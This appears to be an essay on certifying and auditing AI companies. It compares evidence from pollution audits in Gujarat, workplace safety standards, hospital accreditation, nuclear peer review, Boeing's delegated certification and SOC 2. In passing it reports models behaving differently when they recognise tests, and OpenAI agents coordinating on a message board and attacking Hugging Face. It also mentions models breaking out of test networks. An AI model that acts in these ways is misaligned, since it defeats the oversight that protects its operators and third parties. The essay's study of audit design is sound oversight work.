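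The value of a certificate depends on how often the certifier passes firms that should have failed. Suppose 1,000 firms apply, of which 700 manage AI soundly and 300 do not. Two certifiers each pass 95% of the sound firms, but the strict one passes 40% of the unsound firms and the lax one passes 80%.

| Certifier | Sound firms that pass | Unsound firms that pass | Chance that a certified firm is sound |
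|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 665 of 700 | 120 of 300 | 665 ÷ 785 = 85% |
| Lax | 665 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 665 ÷ 905 = 73% |

Without seeing a certificate, a buyer would give a firm a 70% chance of being sound. A certificate from the strict certifier raises this to 85%, which is useful, but one from the lax certifier raises it only to 73%, which is hardly worth the fee. Certifiers are accredited because the two certificates look the same and the lax certifier may well earn more, since it issues 905 certificates while the strict one issues 785.

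The result also depends on who applies. If all the unsound firms apply for a certificate to reassure customers, but half of the sound ones don't apply, the strict certifier passes about 333 sound firms and 120 unsound ones. The chance that a certified firm is sound falls to 73%, even though the certifier is just as careful as before.

Only 16% of the firms that the strict certifier turned down are sound, so a refusal is more informative than a pass. But buyers rarely hear of refusals and cannot tell a firm that failed from one that never applied. All these figures are invented. Nobody has measured how many unsound AI companies pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and doing so would first require an agreed definition of "unsound".

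### Proposals for independent audits

An audit that goes deeper than a certifier's sample could stop more unsound companies from passing. In 2021 Gregory Falco, Ben Shneiderman and colleagues from six countries proposed independent audits of AI in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to UMIACS's summary of the proposal, *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), companies would assess risks in advance, keep records detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct a failure, and face enforcement of safety requirements. Audits would be annual, as in finance, and courts and government agencies could later make them compulsory. Shneiderman acknowledged that the framework would need testing and refinement.

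Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. He argued that companies building the most capable AI models should have independent safety audits rather than assess themselves, as reported in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI is a think tank that plans trial audits but does not intend to become the industry's auditor.

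*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company. An audit of a public product can be accurate and still miss a riskier model that only employees use. The audit can also go out of date when the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Safe parts may combine into an unsafe system, and protecting the product does not stop thieves from copying the model from a poorly protected server.

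The paper sets out four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much it can support:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can use | What they can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system, some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in policy | Practice that differs from the documents |
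| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Logs, past incidents, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, careful fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

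Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and they describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

A level 1 audit would probably have missed the trouble at OpenAI, because level 1 auditors focus on one system and accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A level 2 audit in early July might have found the agents' message board, since auditors would have read recent incident records and talked to the people who wrote them. The auditors would still have had to recognise that the message board was important, which OpenAI's own leaders failed to do.

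The paper recommends that private firms do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. Its reasons are that governments struggle to hire enough experts and that no single body should have too much power over AI. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law that creates a similar pilot programme, in which independent organisations verify whether AI systems meet goals set by the state. The White House Accord also calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, so the companies that signed it will need standards for that role.

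### Insurers as enforcers

Insurers could give companies a financial reason to accept these audits. Falco and colleagues suggest lower premiums for self-driving cars with documented safety records. An insurer has a better incentive than a certifier in one respect, because it has to pay if it misjudges a company.

Brundage and colleagues explain that AI is currently hard to insure because its risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood, and that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. Audits could provide the data that insurers need to set prices. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. The company, which stands to gain if audits become normal, is one of AVERI's funders, and two of its staff are among the paper's many authors.

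Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to count and small enough for an insurer to pay for. If a policy covers up to $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes $50 million of damage or $5 billion. Raising the premium may also be cheaper for the insurer than investigating how a company runs its tests. Insurers are therefore more likely to improve ordinary business software than to prevent a catastrophe.

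### Objections to certification

Critics fear that companies will treat a minimum standard as the target, learning what the auditor looks for and doing no more. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that this has happened with existing rules, and offer the higher levels of their certificate as the remedy. These would help if customers demanded them, but companies have little reason to go beyond the lowest level if most customers accept it.

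Customers may not care about certificates, since they often choose by price, convenience or brand. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call this perhaps the most practical objection. They reply that certificates must become part of decisions that people already have to make, such as public purchasing, investment and insurance. There is some movement in this direction. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* described limited market demand, whereas Bright Defense now describes customers asking for ISO/IEC 42001. *Market Development*, from the US government's NTIA, mentions a stronger incentive, in which legislators would protect certified companies from some lawsuits. That would make lax certification dangerous, because victims could lose their claim against a company that should never have passed.

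Models also change faster than certificates are renewed. At one major release every 110 days, a three-year certificate would span about ten models. This is a serious problem for product certificates but a smaller one for management certificates, since a company's rules for approving a release can stay the same while its models change. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. Matters that change slowly, such as governance, would get periodic reviews, and software would monitor the rest. The idea is good, but it depends on the company reporting its changes or giving auditors a way to see them.

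Even an up-to-date test may not predict how a system behaves in use. Capable models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles ran cleaner during emissions tests. Real users also do things that testers never thought of. The usual remedy is to keep monitoring the system after release, which works for errors that are visible and reversible. If a model's first failure could do great harm, certifiers would have to rely more on barriers that hold however the model behaves, such as a test network with no physical connection to the internet.

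Finally, auditors may lack the necessary access or skills. In January 2026 most outside evaluators of frontier AI had only the access any customer has, according to Brundage and colleagues, and depended on the companies' goodwill for anything more. Ema and colleagues list a shortage of qualified people among the obstacles, along with a public that expects more assurance than an audit can give. ISO/IEC 42006 addresses the skills of certifiers, but someone who can audit a management system doesn't necessarily know how a model might escape. Brundage and colleagues suggest teams that combine specialists from several organisations, and limits on staff moving between auditors and the companies they examine. At level 3 and above, they want someone other than the company to pay the auditor. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but nobody has settled who should pay instead.

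## What certification and auditing have achieved in other industries

Researchers have tested only a few questions about certification in large field experiments. One of these experiments, on factory pollution in India, tested whether it matters who pays the auditor. Most of the other evidence comes from comparing organisations that have a certificate with those that don't. For some of the best-known arrangements, including those in nuclear power and aircraft manufacture, the only evidence is the historical record.

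### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure what the plant releases and report to the regulator. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, despite strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

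Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and put about half, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

| | Ordinary plants (240) | Reformed plants (233) |
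|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, on average 24,000 rupees | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of in advance | Engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings match the rechecks |

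Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of ordinary plants. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Auditors who invented readings presumably chose ones that narrowly passed because much lower readings would have attracted more attention.

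Across all pollutants, auditors of ordinary plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% at reformed plants. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once also reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result. The new rules did not end false reporting, since a suspicious number of particle readings at reformed plants still fell just below the limit.

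About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at reformed plants than at ordinary ones. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

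The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few ordinary plants had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell by almost half. They had good reasons to think these readings were real, including the plants' records of earlier violations.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, but two findings offer clues. Reported pollution at reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after an unexpected recheck at one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. For instance, if plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone rechecks a fifth of the auditor's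 work.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. The state also fixed the auditors' fee in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. J-PAL gives no measurements of the auditors' accuracy since then, and a reform that works while researchers are watching may work less well once it becomes routine.

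### Certified factories and their injuries

Outside Gujarat, firms usually choose whether to seek a certificate. Simply comparing certified and uncertified firms is then misleading, because a well-run firm may be both safer and more willing to invite an auditor. Researchers' two main ways of dealing with this are to match each certified firm with an uncertified one that looked similar beforehand and to compare how the two groups changed over time.

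*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used matching to study ISO 9001, the quality management standard on which many later management standards are modelled, in a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. It compared companies that adopted the standard with companies that had been about equally likely to adopt it but had not. The estimates of that likelihood were based on company characteristics, including past injury costs.

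*Quality Management and Job Quality* found that companies that adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard were far less likely to go out of business than matched companies that did not, and that surviving adopters grew faster and paid more. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The difference in survival may overstate the standard's effect, because a company that expects to close next year is unlikely to spend money on a quality certificate, and the matching may not have captured what managers knew about their company's prospects. The weak result for injuries is easier to believe, because ISO 9001 is about consistent products, not worker safety.

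OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes in each group. If injuries fell from ten a year to seven at certified workplaces, and from 12 to 11 at uncertified ones, this method would count only the extra improvement of two injuries a year, not the certified workplaces' lower starting level.

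Workplaces that sought the certificate had fewer injuries to begin with. Certification then led to an estimated 20% fewer injuries and illnesses, and 24% fewer cases serious enough to restrict someone's duties or move them to other work. Both findings are useful to a buyer, because a certificate identifies a safer supplier whether or not certification made it safer. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory should consider only the reduction that certification caused, because compulsion would bring in firms that had chosen not to seek it.

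The method cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time as certification. A new plant manager might apply for the certificate and replace the most dangerous machine in the same year. The injury figures also come from employers, and a certified employer might record injuries more thoroughly or be more inclined to hide them.

In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) also found better safety after certification among 211 manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges. The gains were larger in companies whose operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, the two features that Charles Perrow thought made accidents inevitable. This is encouraging for AI, but the study covers the overall performance of listed manufacturers and doesn't show that certification would prevent an accident like the one at Three Mile Island.

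The evidence is stronger for inspections that firms neither choose nor pay for. California's workplace safety agency selects some workplaces for inspection at random, and Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this selection much like a clinical trial, as ISHN's *Study* describes. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors worked for the government and could impose fines, so the result is better evidence about regulation than about certification.

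### What accreditation does for hospital patients

Hospital certification is called "accreditation", although the inspectors examine the hospital rather than another certifier. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 76 studies from 22 countries. Accredited hospitals generally followed recommended procedures more closely, had a better safety culture and discharged patients sooner. However, their patients were no more satisfied and were just as likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Results for deaths and infections were contradictory, and staff, particularly nurses, often reported more stress.

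Only one of the 76 studies was a randomised trial, and 21 covered a single hospital. At least one of the reviewers worked for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation body. *Impact of hospital accreditation on quality improvement in health*, a 2023 review, is less favourable and finds inconsistent results and little evidence that accreditation works.

A large American comparison found almost no benefit to patients from hospital accreditation. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) reports that Harvard researchers found that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, and that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest American accreditor, did no better than those accredited by its rivals. Crist gives the readmission rates for medical conditions as 22.4% at accredited hospitals and 23.2% at the others. State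 inspectors reviewed the unaccredited hospitals, so the study suggests that private accreditors are about as good as state inspectors, not that inspection is useless.

Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation by counting 170 statistical articles, of which 79% favoured accreditation or certification and 2% were negative. Counting articles gives a weak study of one hospital the same weight as a strong study of thousands, and researchers may not publish when they find no effect. Pellegrini argues more convincingly that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, since it cannot improve every aspect of care.

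Accreditation can fail to improve quality when passing becomes the goal, as happened in Mexico. Only accredited hospitals could treat patients under a public insurance scheme and receive its money. By 2017, 542 of the country's 962 public hospitals had accreditation. In *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) analysed records from 2000 to 2017 and found no overall improvement in quality. In one of their two analyses, deaths in health ministry hospitals rose after accreditation by 1.28 per 1,000 patients discharged.

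Accreditation seems unlikely to have caused the rise in deaths, which Gutiérrez and colleagues cannot explain. Accredited hospitals may have received sicker patients, but the researchers doubt that this was the reason. The lack of improvement is easier to explain, because earlier interviews suggested that some hospitals had passed by sharing staff and equipment, moving them from one hospital to another for inspections. An AI company could similarly lend its best security engineers to whichever team the auditors were about to visit.

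One hospital study examined the effect of the inspection itself. The Joint Commission arrives unannounced, so researchers could compare patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted to the same hospital up to three weeks before or after. This comparison avoids the problem that better hospitals may seek accreditation. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, according to *Lower mortality during TJC surveys*. In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks (Healthcare Dive), or about one fewer death per 550 patients. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found a larger fall at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%.

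The fall did not seem to come from anything the inspectors specifically check, such as hospital-acquired infections. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suspected staff were more careful when someone was watching. If so, inspection works, but only while the inspectors are there.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, tries to monitor plants continuously. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, observing work and interviewing staff, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The chief executives of the other companies see the grades, though the public does not, so a poor grade embarrasses a plant's owner in front of the people best able to judge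 it.

Embarrassment alone did not always get plants to improve. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives soon left. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees saw the regulator as essential to INPO's power. The industry's mutual insurer adds financial pressure by considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

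The average American reactor went from several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year around 1980 to well under one. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, since every nuclear operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's teams nor the regulator's inspectors, who were based at the plant, had caught it in time.

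AI companies have nothing like this, and insurers cannot yet price their risks well enough to fill the same role. Secrecy is another obstacle. In 1979 most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so they could show their methods to engineers from other companies without losing customers. Frontier AI companies would be showing their most valuable secrets to direct competitors. They might still agree to inspect one another's test networks and incident records, which reveal much less about how to build a better model.

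### Boeing's employees as certifiers

American aviation law lets the regulator delegate some of its checks to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to examine every part of a new airliner, and the people who know a design best usually work for its maker. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office with about 45 staff oversaw them.

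The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not know this. The software relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, pilots who had never heard of the software, or did not fully understand it, struggled against it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

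*Unsafe at any AUC* describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well on its KC-46 military tanker, although the version on the 737 MAX differed in crucial ways. A check that relies on an earlier success is only as reliable as the comparison between the two systems. AI developers risk the same mistake when they argue that a new model is safe because it resembles the last one.

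The delegated employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, which a congressional committee later published, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

Delegation was normal in aviation for decades while flying became very safe, so it can work. The 737 MAX shows that it depends on the regulator hearing about design changes and having enough people to question them. Self-assessment of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act gives the maker even more freedom than Boeing had, because an employee who assesses a hiring platform works only for its maker, whereas Boeing's delegated employees also owed a duty to the regulator.

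### How buyers made SOC 2 hard to refuse

For a SOC 2 report, which OpenAI displays among its badges, an accountant checks a company's data security controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body. No law generally requires American software companies to get one, but those that want to sell to large businesses often need it because the customers' security departments ask for it before signing a contract. A "type 1" report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

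The buyer gets a report, often under a confidentiality agreement, that lists the tests and any failures the accountant found. If the buyer reads it, the report is more useful than a certificate, which shows only that the seller passed. Many buyers probably just confirm that the report exists. The seller also chooses and pays the accountant, as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the reform. The seller decides which criteria to include beyond security. No good public evidence shows whether companies with a report suffer fewer break-ins than similar companies without one.

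The spread of SOC 2 therefore shows that buyers can make an audit almost universal without a law, but it doesn't show that the audit works. A similar trend has begun with ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, which customers increasingly request. Buyers have a strong reason to ask about data security because any leaked data would be theirs. They have much less reason to ask how a supplier tests its models' hacking skills, because a model that escapes may harm a third party instead, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

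### Which of these conditions exist for AI

The cases differ in who controls the checker, whether anyone checks without warning, and what failure costs:

| Case | Who chooses and pays the checker | Surprise checks | Cost of failure | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, before the reform | The plant | None expected | Penalties, but based on false reports | 29% of readings falsely passed |
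| Gujarat, after the reform | A lottery chooses, a central fund pays | A fifth of readings | Penalties up to disconnection | About 5% falsely passed; less pollution |
| OHSAS 18001 | The company | Not usual | Loss of the certificate | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Joint Commission | The hospital | Yes | Loss of accreditation | Slightly fewer deaths in inspection weeks |
| INPO | The industry jointly | Not usual | Higher premiums, pressure from peers and the regulator | Fewer emergency shutdowns, with no comparison group |
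| Boeing's delegation | The manufacturer employs the checkers | Not usual | Regulator can withhold approval | Missed a fatal design flaw |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The AI company | Not usual | Loss of the certificate | Unknown |

Injuries apparently fell under OHSAS 18001 even though companies chose and paid their own auditors, which is evidence against the view that a company must never choose its auditor. One explanation is that many of these companies wanted to become safer, and the standard gave them a method. A company that pollutes to save money has no such motive, so its auditor has to be much more independent. AI companies probably have mixed motives. They want their models to be reliable, because customers notice when they aren't, but they have less to gain from discovering a reason to delay a release.

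AI companies mostly choose and pay their own auditors and certifiers. Even the unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's permission to enter. Anthropic's trust must approve the reviewers of the company's risk reports, which is a step towards independence. Under a system closer to the one in the Gujarat experiment, every large developer would pay into a fund and a public body would assign approved auditors by lot. Finding enough auditors would be difficult. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, and more firms wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Far fewer organisations can judge whether a frontier model might escape, and some would have to withdraw from the lottery because they also work for a competitor.

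Accreditation bodies watch certifiers at work, but an auditor who knows that an assessor is in the room will naturally be thorough. In Gujarat, auditors did not know which of their pollution readings would be randomly rechecked. Rechecks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a second auditor can read exactly the same logs as the first. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so a recheck ten days later may differ even if the first reading was honest. Interviews are harder to repeat, and a company may have replaced the model by the time the second team arrives.

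Accreditation bodies could repeat the Gujarat experiment with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. They could assign certifiers at random to half of the companies due for an audit, then send a second team to a fifth of them to see how often the first had missed a serious failure. This would begin to show how many unsound companies pass, which is the figure that matters most to a buyer. The experiment would not work for frontier developers alone, because there are too few of them to divide into groups.

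**Consequences.** In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits, so plants had reason to fear accurate reports. By contrast, the European Commission had not yet used its power to fine AI companies by early December 2026. Gujarat's plants cut pollution where they expected punishment and hardly changed elsewhere. AI companies may likewise fix what regulators punish and neglect near misses, which most of the new rules do not require them to report.

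Pollution and injuries can be counted, but measurable outcomes are the hardest condition for AI to meet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation and medicines, which have compulsory reporting of accidents and side effects. The United States has no general, standardised channel for reporting AI failures.

Even with better reporting, serious AI incidents would be too rare for a study of certified and uncertified developers to find a 20% reduction, the size of the OHSAS 18001 effect. To have a good chance of detecting a reduction that size, researchers comparing two equally large groups need about 350 events in the uncertified group, even if the events are independent. AI companies have disclosed about ten break-ins by their models this year, and a catastrophe might happen once or never.

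Auditors can instead count failures of the safeguards, which happen more often than disasters. For the closed-network test described earlier, they could record how many runs began before anyone had checked the barriers and how long staff took to respond to each alert. These figures could mislead in the same way as BP's injury rate, because a company might respond to every alert promptly and still have an unmonitored connection. A surprise attempt to send data out of the network would be a better measure, because it tests the barrier itself, takes little effort to repeat, and gives a result that neither the company nor its auditor can easily distort.
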